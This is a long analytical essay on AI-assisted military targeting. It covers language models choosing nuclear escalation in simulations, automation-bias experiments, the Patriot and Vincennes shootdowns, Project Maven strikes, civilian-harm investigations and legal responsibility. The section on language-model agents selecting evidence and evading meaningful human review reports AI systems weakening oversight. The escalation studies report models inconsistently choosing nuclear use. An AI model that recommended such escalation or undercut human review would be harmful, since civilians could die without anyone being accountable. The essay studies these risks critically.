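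Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the options. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. The answers were not close to random, since a model that gave its usual answer 85% of the time would give the same answer all five times on just 44% of questions. It is more worrying that on 24% of the questions a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once would not see that another attempt might produce the other answer. Software could ask five times and show the officer any disagreement, but agreement would not prove an answer right. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

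The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. Across all models, the nuclear share was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States in otherwise identical scenarios. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some countries do threaten to use nuclear weapons earlier than others. The effect of the country's identity may help explain why Drinkall found so little difference between regions, since the countries in that experiment were unnamed, which gave the models less to associate with a particular government.

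OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced the models that Payne and Jensen tested, so the exact rates are out of date. The studies also had models play heads of state and choose whether to escalate, whereas the language model in Maven is known to have helped staff sort and summarise targets. Wood and colleagues warn that criticisms of one type of AI system do not always apply to another. A test closer to Maven's use would give a model several hundred target files, some containing evidence that the site is civilian, and count how often its summaries omit that evidence.

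### Using software to find civilians

Supporters of military AI reply that people make terrible mistakes too, and that software can notice civilians whom tired analysts overlook. Larry Lewis criticises militaries for rarely asking for such features. He and Andrew Ilachinski wrote the 2022 report *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, cited in a policy note by the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS, 2025).

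False alarms do much less harm in this use. Suppose analysts have approved 1,000 strikes and overlooked civilians at 30 of the sites. A program then checks all 1,000, detects the civilians at 80% of those 30 sites and raises a false alarm at 5% of the others. That makes 24 correct alarms and about 49 false ones, so about two thirds of the alarms are wrong, but each alarm leads to a second look at a site rather than a strike. Staff would recheck about 73 sites and have a chance to stop 24 strikes that might have killed the overlooked civilians.

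The program would still miss six sites, and staff might check less carefully if they took the lack of a warning as proof that a place was empty. The people it missed would often be those SIPRI is concerned about, such as wheelchair users or families without phones. An overhead camera also cannot count people indoors.

No one appears to have published a count of how many overlooked civilians such software has found in a real campaign. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for Airwars of early military AI in Somalia, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that the AI had reduced harm. A military could test the software fairly, without risking anyone's life, by running it on old strike files. Testers would count how many of the civilians later found by investigators it flagged, and how many false alarms it raised on files where there were none.

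## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

A false alarm causes no deaths if the reviewing officer rejects it, so the chance that a wrong target gets through is the chance that the machine errs multiplied by the chance that the reviewer accepts the error. If 5% of the machine's recommendations are wrong, 1,000 recommendations contain 50 errors. A reviewer who catches 80% of those errors lets 10 through, and one who catches 30% lets 35 through.

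Armed forces have published speeds, volumes and the occasional detection rate for their software, but none appears to have published the share of errors that its reviewers catch. That share can also depend on how accurate the machine is. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people over-relied on an aid more often when its accuracy was consistently high than when it varied. A more accurate machine could therefore lead to more wrong strikes. If an upgrade cut the error rate from 5% to 2%, but the reviewer relaxed and caught 30% of errors instead of 80%, 14 wrong targets in 1,000 would get through instead of 10.

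Reviewers can trust the machine too much or too little. Automation bias can lead them to follow bad advice, or to overlook something because the machine raised no alert. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is reliable. An officer who rejected every recommendation would catch every mistaken one, but would also reject a correct recommendation to strike a howitzer that is shelling a town.

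### Identifying aircraft with a fallible adviser

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's, judging by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then did ten test rounds, in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to decide and part of the aircraft was hidden.

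In most test rounds, participants then received a second opinion and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right. This produced eight conditions, and in a ninth, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

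Participants changed their answer after 23% of the opinions. When the adviser was an algorithm, the probability of switching was about 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for people with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think the middle group switched most because people who know a little about AI overestimate how much they understand. People who got every practice aircraft wrong switched more than 25% of the time on an algorithm's advice, while those with a perfect score switched about 20% of the time for a well-tested algorithm and 16% for one still in testing.

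The adviser was wrong in about half the rounds, so a changed answer could correct a mistake or introduce one, and these rates count both. With only two answers to choose from, such advice is no better than a coin toss, and an army would soon stop using a program that gave it. The experiment provides evidence about whose advice people accept, but not about how closely they check a program that has been right 500 times in a row.

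### The West Point comparison

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. To measure the effect of right and wrong advice, they looked only at AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer themselves.

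| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched after any advice (the paper's tables) | 14% | 23% |
| Switched after any advice (the paper's text) | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of easier rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
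| Counted as rejecting right AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The two pairs of rates for wrong advice have different denominators. The lower pair includes rounds in which the advice was right. The higher pair covers only rounds with wrong advice, and the researchers adjusted it for age, sex, practice score, background in AI and attitudes to it. The higher pair is the better guide to how often a reviewer accepts an error. The paper does not explain why its tables and text give different rates for switching after any advice. On either measure, the cadets switched somewhat more than half as often as the public.

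Even the higher pair of figures understates how many errors would get through. It counts only people who switched from a right answer to a wrong one, and leaves out those who had already misidentified the aircraft and whose mistake the algorithm confirmed. In a headquarters, those errors would get through too. If participants' first answers were right as often as in the practice rounds, about 31% of the wrong labels would have got past the cadets and 66% past the public. The true shares were probably higher, because the practice rounds were easier than the test.

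The figures for rejecting correct advice seem to include participants who had already given the right answer and so had nothing to change. If the advice was right in half of these rounds, 45% of all rounds would mean that people rejected about nine in ten pieces of good advice. The figures are therefore poor evidence of aversion, and they don't show whether the cadets were good at spotting bad advice or just slow to change their minds.

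#### Were the cadets better calibrated?

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, meaning closer to what the adviser deserved. Their best evidence is that cadets switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser (8.5%) as for one still in testing (4.6%), while the public hardly distinguished between them. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is a sensible habit for an officer, but it did not help the cadets here, because the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random to both kinds of adviser.

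The cadets were also much better at the task, while the public's 52% in practice was barely better than guessing. Someone who can see that the wing tips don't match has less reason to take advice than someone who is guessing, so the gap may reflect skill at recognising aircraft more than judgement about AI. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. In the same analysis, background in AI made no significant difference, which weakens the suggestion that the cadets' exposure to AI helps explain the result. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove what caused it.

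The public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, and many people learned about AI's mistakes from chatbots during those years. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little because identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. That is true of the first answer, but less obviously so of the decision to trust an algorithm.

The cadets were volunteers who earned a little course credit for a survey that took about 12 minutes. Nobody would die if they were wrong, no commander was waiting for them to say yes, and they judged only ten aircraft, too few for boredom to set in. They also gave their own answer before seeing the algorithm's, whereas a Maven user sees the yellow box first. The 8% is therefore probably close to a best case. An experiment with experienced officers working through a full shift of mostly correct recommendations would be much more useful.

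### Patriot and the Vincennes

Accidents with air-defence systems provide evidence from real combat. On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army crew operating a Patriot missile battery saw the radar symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. It appeared to be coming straight at them. They fired and destroyed a British Tornado jet that was descending to its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard.

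The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists many contributing causes. The Patriot battery's computer used very broad criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles. The jet's automatic identification equipment had a fault, and the battery had not loaded one set of the codes it needed to identify friendly aircraft. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice at recognising false alarms. The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

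Patriot also shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18, and the U.S. Army (2004) counts three deaths in the two incidents. According to Breaking Defense, two of Patriot's 11 launches in the war hit allied aircraft. SpaceNews reported that a Pentagon advisory panel found that the systems had too much autonomy and that soldiers should have played a greater role in choosing targets. But Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) point out in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that in some of the incidents a person did confirm the attack on a wrongly identified object. John Hawley, an Army psychologist with 35 years' experience of Patriot, wrote that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

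Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita treat the Patriot shootdowns as a case of automation bias, but the crew that shot down the Tornado followed their rules of engagement and had hardly any evidence that the system had mislabelled it. With the same equipment, a more sceptical crew's only useful option would have been to wait while apparently under attack. The Army over-relied on the system more than the crew did. It had taught its soldiers to trust the system and sent them to war without the means to check it. Training had also weakened their ability to check. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing which found that, after 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles, Patriot officers had lost some of the skills they needed to track everything in the air.

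The US Navy ran its similar Aegis system differently, with several sailors helping to identify each aircraft, but this did not prevent a much worse accident. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner was climbing slowly in a civilian air corridor. The crew concluded that it was descending at fighter speed, possibly to attack them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and an Iraqi jet had hit another US warship the year before.

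The Aegis system on the Vincennes had the correct data. Kahn and colleagues, in the West Point paper, say the crew rejected it, which would make this a case of algorithm aversion. But Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that sailors misread the data and passed the wrong information to the captain, Will Rogers, who ordered the launch. On that account, nobody decided to distrust the machine, and Rogers never received a correct reading to reject. The case is therefore weak evidence of aversion and much better evidence that correct data on a screen may never reach the person who decides, particularly when everyone expects an attack. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that, after the inquiry, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced psychological testing for operators and changes to the displays.

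### When an agent selects the evidence

Patriot and Aegis crews at least knew which sensors they were relying on. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) is about agents built on large language models, which could choose for themselves which sensors to use. The model in such an agent breaks a goal into steps, uses other software or equipment to carry them out, checks the results and tries again if it has not reached the goal.

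Davidovic argues that AI agents leave the officer who approves a strike with little to judge, because of the same abilities that make them attractive to armies with more data than analysts can read. She calls these abilities initiative, interpretation, goal-directedness and dynamic memory. For example, an agent ordered to find the guns shelling a village might send a second drone to look under some trees. It might decide that a radio intercept and a blurred image refer to the same howitzer, and drop its search of the next valley. It might also accept a weaker match than usual because shade had changed a vehicle's colour on an earlier mission.

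She argues that human judgement must be a meaningful part of the explanation for why an army struck one target and not another. She thinks most of that explanation lies in the mission's aims and in how the evidence was selected and interpreted. If an AI agent selected and interpreted the evidence, she considers a human signature at the end "window-dressing".

Critics might reply that developers and testers have already exercised human judgement. Davidovic answers that an agent which rewrites its own sub-goals and draws on its memory of past missions has moved too far from their intentions. This is convincing for steps that the agent improvises. But developers can write fixed rules that the language model cannot reinterpret, such as one that excludes any building without an image from the past week. A human decision would then explain why those buildings were not on the list. Davidovic recommends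 some fixed components of this kind, which suggests that some of the necessary human judgement can still be exercised before deployment.

She also doubts that people could supervise an agent as it runs. The agent would make too many choices too quickly, so other AI systems would have to monitor it, and people would end up judging the software's performance instead of the target. She is probably right about live supervision. A team could still take 50 finished cases a week, rebuild each one from the raw data without the agent, and compare the results. That might come too late for those 50 targets, but it would show how often the agent leaves out something important.

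The most obvious reply is that a person still makes the final decision. Davidovic compares this person to a prosecutor who hears from a police officer that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun. The officer leaves out a video that proves the suspect's alibi, and the prosecutor charges an innocent person mainly because of that omission.

The comparison works only if the prosecutor had no practical way to find the video. A prosecutor who could have searched the police files, and had time to, would share the blame. An officer who can open live footage of a howitzer can likewise check the target, whatever the agent highlighted. Davidovic's argument is much stronger when an agent has sorted thousands of messages and put a name on a list.

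Human analysts have always selected evidence for commanders too. Davidovic emphasises that a person exercised the judgement in those cases, which may matter a great deal for responsibility. Catching mistakes depends more on whether anyone can recover what the selection left out. A commander can ask an analyst what else there was. An AI agent could answer the same question, but its answer would be another selection by the same model.

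Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far armies have adopted such agents. Her main example, Anduril's Lattice platform, combines data from thousands of sensors, but she knows of no public evidence that a language-model agent runs it. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents in battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Davidovic considers a ban unrealistic and instead wants governments to stop treating human approval as the main safeguard. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that some witnesses at a congressional hearing in September took a similar view of human approval.

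### Designing a better review

The most useful change would probably be to have reviewers judge the evidence before they see the machine's label, as the cadets did. Kahn and colleagues cite research which found that the best designs make people verify an output independently, while explanations that are simplistic or demanding can increase misplaced trust. However, identifying an object takes longer than confirming a label, and a reviewer who looks at the same picture can catch only the errors visible in it. To check an old database entry, such as the one for the school in Minab, a reviewer needs information the entry was not based on, such as a recent image. The Patriot crew needed information about the wider airspace.

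#### Displaying uncertainty

The cadets' response to the adviser's testing suggests that trained people would use information about reliability. Others may not, since people with little trust in AI in Horowitz and Kahn's full sample paid less attention to how well the developers had tested the algorithm. A model can be confident in a wrong label, so an officer would learn more from a track record than from a confidence score. For example, the officer might learn that 150 of the last 200 objects the program labelled as howitzers in woodland were howitzers. The military would have to collect such records separately for woods, open fields and towns.

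Warnings about uncertainty also have to be rare. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a medical treatment machine that often halted with a badly explained error message. Operators got used to pressing P to proceed, dozens or even hundreds of times a day. During a real malfunction, one operator restarted the machine several times and unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses.

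#### Minimum review times

Software could block approval of a target until a set time has passed. With a ten-minute minimum, 20 reviewers could approve at most 120 targets an hour, and a commander who wanted more would have to assign more people. But an officer could wait out the ten minutes without reviewing the file, and the time is of little use if the file contains nothing to check. A delay helps most when new evidence arrives in the meantime, as it probably would have with the Tornado. A delay could be fatal when an incoming missile is real, so a fixed minimum suits planned strikes better than air defence.

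#### A second reviewer

Two reviewers can catch more errors than one if they work independently. Of the 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations, two reviewers who each catch 30% would together miss about 25, compared with 35 for one reviewer. If each catches 80%, two would miss 2, compared with 10 for one. If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and goes along with it, the second review catches few additional errors. Several people aboard the Vincennes worked on identification, but the captain depended on what the others told him. Second reviewers should therefore see the evidence but not the first reviewer's verdict.

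Requiring two reviewers to approve each target, like requiring two sensors to agree, also loses more real targets. If either reviewer can veto a target and each independently rejects 10% of the real ones by mistake, together they will reject 19%. Such a mistake matters far more when the target is a missile launcher about to fire than when it is a factory.

#### Planted errors

Commanders cannot know whether any of these measures works until they test how many errors their reviewers catch. They could plant known mistakes in the queue, such as a school labeled as a barracks, while making sure that no planted target can reach a weapon. This would also give reviewers the practice with false alarms that the Patriot crews lacked, and make errors common enough to be worth looking for. If a program errs once in 500 recommendations, a reviewer may go days without seeing a mistake and stop expecting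 one.

The test needs a fair number of planted targets. If reviewers catch 30 out of 100, their true catch rate is probably between about 22% and 40%, but if they catch 3 out of 10, it could easily be anywhere from 11% to 60%. The planted targets must also resemble the program's real errors, because reviewers who spot a hospital with a red cross on its roof may still miss a school whose database entry is seven years old. A planted target in a live queue could be attacked if the block on attacking it fails. Staff could avoid that risk by running the test on a copy of the queue, but reviewers who know it is a test will probably check more carefully than they would on a night shift during a war.

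## Civilian harm, investigations and responsibility

A military could plant errors to measure how many mistakes its reviewers catch. Outsiders can only examine the resulting strikes and ask whether civilians died more or less often once software helped choose the targets. Shabibi reports that the number of US strikes in Iraq and Syria that used Project Maven's algorithms is still secret. The best public evidence is two strikes and one comparison of deaths in Somalia.

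### Two strikes, in Syria and Iraq

One night in October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. About 300 metres away, three men were driving home through the Syrian village of Barisha after a day's work at an olive press. US forces had pointed most of their surveillance at the compound, and the people watching missed a vehicle that Maven's computer vision detected. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two of the men, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off the right arm of the third, Barakat. Katrina Manson's history of the project first made Maven's part public in 2026. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

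On this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle, so a test that counted only false labels would classify Barisha as a success for Maven. Someone then decided that the vehicle was a threat, and the published accounts do not explain why. The detection still mattered, because the vehicle would probably have driven on if nobody had noticed it.

The Iraqi case is less clear. On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on a US base in Jordan. One strike hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student standing a few metres away. Later that month Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped find the targets. The US military eventually accepted that it had killed one civilian that night, and al-Rawi's brother received a letter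 of condolence dated January 2025. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) suggests that no military had acknowledged such a death before.

When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error, a Central Command spokesperson first said that an internal investigation had found no indication of AI at any point in the targeting. The spokesperson then said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described. If the second answer is true, the first is weak evidence that AI was not used, because investigators will find no sign of AI in a file that has no place to record it. Airwars has read hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm, and says they have not covered the technology used to choose targets.

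None of this proves that AI made a mistake, because Moore was describing the strikes in general and the car may have been the intended target, with al-Rawi an unseen bystander. But a wrong label in western Iraq is plausible, since US officials have said that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30% in deserts where the weather changes the landscape.

Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law, told The Independent (*‘We want to use it for everything’*, 2026) that a state has a responsibility to know whether it used AI in a strike. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs much of Project Maven, uses AI so routinely that it has created a standard label for intelligence products made with it. That label is part of what the military would need to meet this responsibility, but staff would have to copy it into the strike file.

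### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven's algorithms reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia that US special forces used, in December 2017. Airwars compared the two years before with the two years after. The counts below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), and the deaths per strike are calculated from them.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
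|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect more strikes and 19 reflect deadlier ones. The change in the last row, from one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) to one in five of 153 (about 31), could easily have arisen by chance because the numbers are so small.

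The United States loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia before Maven arrived there, though Maven might still have led to more strikes, since it was meant to find more targets faster. In March 2017 President Donald Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians (The Intercept, 2020). The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. Strikes surged in April 2017, eight months before Maven arrived, according to Amnesty International findings reported in Space Daily's *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate*. Purkiss (2018) counted at least 161 US strikes in Yemen and Somalia in Trump's first year, more than triple the year before, and Maven was in Somalia for only the last few weeks of that year.

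The "before" period therefore mixes about fifteen months under the old rules with about nine under the new ones. It would be better to start in April 2017 and compare the months without Maven to the months with it, although this would leave even fewer strikes to analyze.

It is also unclear how much Maven did in Somalia at first. Analysts in the early trial there soon stopped using it, so it cannot have contributed to many civilian deaths during that period. On the other hand, Maven could have prevented some deaths without the benefit being visible, if looser rules caused more.

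The death counts are disputed too. US Africa Command said in 2019 that none of its 110 strikes since June 2017 had killed or injured a civilian. The US military has since confirmed five civilian deaths in Somalia for the whole period from 2007. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* puts the number at 91 to 167, counting only confirmed deaths and those with reasonably good local reporting. The before-and-after comparison counts 104 deaths in four years, which exceeds Airwars' lower figure for the entire campaign, so it presumably includes some weaker reports. Closer scrutiny may also have raised the later count, because investigators who look harder tend to find more deaths. The case studies in Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019), for example, begin with a strike in October 2017.

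The Intercept, Airwars' partner in the research, concedes that other factors contributed and that AI's role is nearly impossible to establish without knowing which strikes used it. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that early AI made US strikes in Somalia visibly safer, but it is poor evidence that AI made them more dangerous.

### The records that could settle it

Researchers would need a record of every strike, and of every target that staff considered and dropped. Each record would have to include:

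- which programs handled the target, in which version and at which step
- what they displayed, including the label, the age of the data and any warning
- what the reviewer opened, for how long, and what the reviewer decided
- the rules in force, the terrain, the weapon and the number of civilians that staff expected nearby
- what happened to civilians, according to outside reports as well as the military's own

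They could then compare strikes made with and without AI in the same month, under the same rules and against the same kind of target. Matching matters because a headquarters might use AI mainly for hard cases or mainly for easy ones. The comparison would be more reliable if some units received the software months before others for reasons unrelated to the fighting, such as a delivery schedule.

Researchers would also need data on many strikes. If AI raised the share of strikes that harm civilians from one in seven to one in five, they would need nearly 700 strikes with AI and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The United States has declared about 300 actions in Somalia since 2007, so even perfect records from there would probably not be enough. The Iran campaign, with 13,000 targets, was large enough, but a military that uses Maven for nearly everything may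 have few strikes without it for comparison.

### The claim that AI protects civilians

A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Such claims have a reasonable basis, since staff with better images and more time can notice people near a target, pick a smaller bomb or wait until the street is empty.

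The most specific evidence comes from an unpublished Pentagon report described in The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence used Maven to develop a tool that gives field commands more information about nearby civilians, which one defence official called a "better layer of protection". The center also built a prototype AI assistant that draws on its data about civilians. In an Army exercise, the assistant reportedly cut the time needed for a civilian assessment by 97%.

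Faster assessments could save lives if busy staff would otherwise skip them. But the figure measures speed, like most of the figures for Maven itself. It is not clear from the published account whether the quick assessments found as many civilians as the slow ones, and nobody has reported results from a real campaign. Precision also doesn't help when the target itself is wrong, as at Minab.

Somebody has to check the assistant's answers, and the center that built it lost 31 of its 40 staff during 2025.

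### The offices that prevent and investigate civilian harm

The center is part of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme, which the Pentagon began in 2022 after years of heavy civilian deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan. Other staff worked inside the regional commands. In the NPR report *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel and Bowman, 2026), Bowman explains that these experts watched who went in and out of a building to work out whether it was a headquarters or a school, and asked whether a smaller bomb would do. Some acted as a red team, arguing against proposed strikes. After a strike, the programme was supposed to help investigate reports of deaths and pass on the lessons.

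Early in 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth offered the top commanders three options for the civilian-protection programme: cut 65% of the staff, keep only a small office in Washington, or abolish it. Nine chose the first and two refused all three, according to ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). Central Command warned that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. Hegseth reduced the staff from a little under 200 to about two dozen, a much deeper cut than the commanders wanted. Central Command had asked to keep all 16 of its staff and said it needed at least nine, but it had only one when the war with Iran began.

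The Army also stopped paying for red-team instructors and for a database that would have stored reports of civilian harm in a standard form. The database was on track for first use in October 2025, according to the DoD Inspector General (2026). The programme had problems before the cuts, including slow hiring and weak direction from its steering committee. By February 2025, it had mostly completed seven of its 11 objectives.

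It is hard to prove that the cuts caused deaths. The false entry behind the Minab strike, for example, predated the programme and went uncorrected even in the years when the programme was best staffed. The effect on investigations is clearer. In May 2026 Admiral Cooper told Congress that he knew of one active civilian casualty investigation arising from 13,629 munitions used in Iran, and that the military had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents in Iran since the war began. Bowman's sources attribute many of the reported casualties to Israeli strikes, but a command that cannot check reports will confirm few of them, regardless of who carried out the strikes.

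The Pentagon publishes an annual count of the civilians it accepts having killed, which few other militaries do. The 2025 count was 153, and CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) notes that the count excludes people killed in strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reports that all 153 died in three incidents in Yemen, each of which Airwars had referred to the military. Airwars counted at least 224 civilian deaths in 30 or more incidents in the Yemen campaign.

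Federal law still requires the Pentagon to follow a civilian casualty policy and to run the center. In May 2026 the inspector general found that the Pentagon might not be complying and recommended a plan to fix this. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, did not agree that a plan was needed, although in April he had proposed restoring the programme with 70 full-time staff. The commanders supported his proposal, but Hegseth had not approved it by 31 August. *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that a group of Western countries met at NATO headquarters in September to discuss protecting civilians in war, and that the United States, which had co-founded the group, sent no delegation.

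### The responsibility gap

Even a thorough investigation may find that a chain of small errors killed a family and that nobody seems to deserve the blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named one version of this problem in his 2004 article *The Responsibility Gap*. People are normally held responsible for a machine because they control it and can foresee what it will do. But a machine that learns may come to behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict. Matthias argued that it would then be unfair to hold them responsible, and that no one else could be held responsible instead.

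In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow argued that a war can be just only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it. Sparrow found no one who could fairly answer for a killing by a weapon that chooses its own targets. The programmers may have warned that the weapon would sometimes choose badly, the commanding officer did not control the choice, and punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

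Decision support differs from Sparrow's case because an identifiable person approves each strike. That person could take the blame without having had the knowledge or control that would make it fair, or so many people could share the blame that none of them is held accountable.

#### Who could answer for a wrong strike

Suppose software labels a farm truck as a rocket launcher, an officer approves the strike after 90 seconds, and a family dies.

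The officer who approved the strike on the truck is the obvious candidate for blame. That seems fair if the officer could have opened live video of the truck with one click and did not. But if the officer had only a label and a score to go on, with forty more targets waiting, much of the blame belongs to whoever arranged the work that way.

Responsibility for a mistaken strike probably lies with the commander. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors are criminally liable if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. But the doctrine applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, and an officer who honestly mistook a truck for a launcher probably did not. Commanders can still be held responsible for their own decisions, such as demanding forty approvals an hour or ignoring a test in which the software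 confused trucks with launchers.

Sometimes the fault lies with a *data owner*, an agency that let a database entry go out of date. Its staff may never have heard of the strike, and a dozen analysts may have neglected the entry over ten years. The agency can discipline them, but a prosecutor would struggle to hold any one of them responsible for a death.

A developer who hid a known defect would deserve blame on almost any view, but if the developer disclosed the error rate and the army used the software anyway, the developer has a good moral defence and possibly a legal one. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court shielded military contractors from lawsuits over design defects if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor had disclosed the dangers it knew of. It is unclear how this test would apply to a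 model that learned its behaviour from data, because no specification describes in detail what the model will do.

A state is responsible for its armed forces' breaches of international law, whichever officer or program was at fault. This removes much of the difficulty of assigning responsibility, because nobody has to find a guilty individual first. After US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the United States paid compensation to China and to the victims, while maintaining that the attack was a mistake. But a state can also decline to pay. Al-Rawi's family says it received no compensation from the US military, and the letter of condolence did not explain how he died.

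#### Whether existing law is enough

These candidates support the reply to Matthias and Sparrow that, for decision support, the responsibility gap is mostly an illusion. People chose the software, tested it, set the pace and approved the strike, and each of them had duties that they met or neglected. Militaries also spread decisions across many people long before AI. The reply seems right for most cases. In the rest, everybody took reasonable care and the software still failed in a way nobody could have expected. A death in such a case resembles an accident with any other complicated machine, and the state can still pay compensation for it.

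Proof is the bigger obstacle. A breach of the law of war is not always a war crime (Rona, 2026, *The Iranian School Strike*), and a war crime generally requires a guilty state of mind. Lawyers who have analysed the Minab strike disagree about what meets that requirement. Lawfare suggests that sufficiently reckless individuals may be guilty. The Asser Institute says a failure to take precautions is not itself a war crime, but gross failures to verify a target can be evidence of intent or recklessness. In a passage quoted by Lawyers, Guns & Money (2026), Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* prefers a more modest route, Article 92 of the US military code, which requires prosecutors to show only that someone had a duty and culpably neglected it.

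Recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and taking it anyway. Software can make this harder to prove, because an officer can cite a confidence score of 92% as a reason for having believed the system's label for the target. Software can also make recklessness easier to prove. If a log shows that the officer dismissed a warning about seven-year-old data after two seconds, prosecutors have better evidence than anyone's memory of a conversation.

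Such a log is useful only once somebody opens a criminal case. The US military usually begins with an administrative investigation, and should refer the matter to criminal investigators if it finds signs of a crime. Research described by Just Security found that the signals a commander sends can strongly influence how far an investigation goes and what it concludes. That commander may also have set the pace of approvals.

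## What the law of war requires of the person who decides

Most of the written rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign, so the treaty did not bind them in the 2026 war. Most of its rules on attacks still bind them as customary law, which develops from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it.

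In 2013 Michael Schmitt, then at the US Naval War College, analysed these rules in a reply to a Human Rights Watch report that called for a ban on autonomous weapons. The last column gives his view of which rules also bind states outside the treaty.

| Rule | Article | Customary law? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only fighters and military objectives | 48, 51, 52 | Yes |
| In case of doubt, treat a person as a civilian | 50 | Generally accepted |
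| In case of doubt, presume that a normally civilian object is not in military use | 52(3) | Disputed |
| Do not attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive | 51, 57 | Yes |
| Take constant care and all feasible precautions | 57 | Yes |
| Review new weapons, means and methods | 36 | Yes for weapons, disputed for methods |

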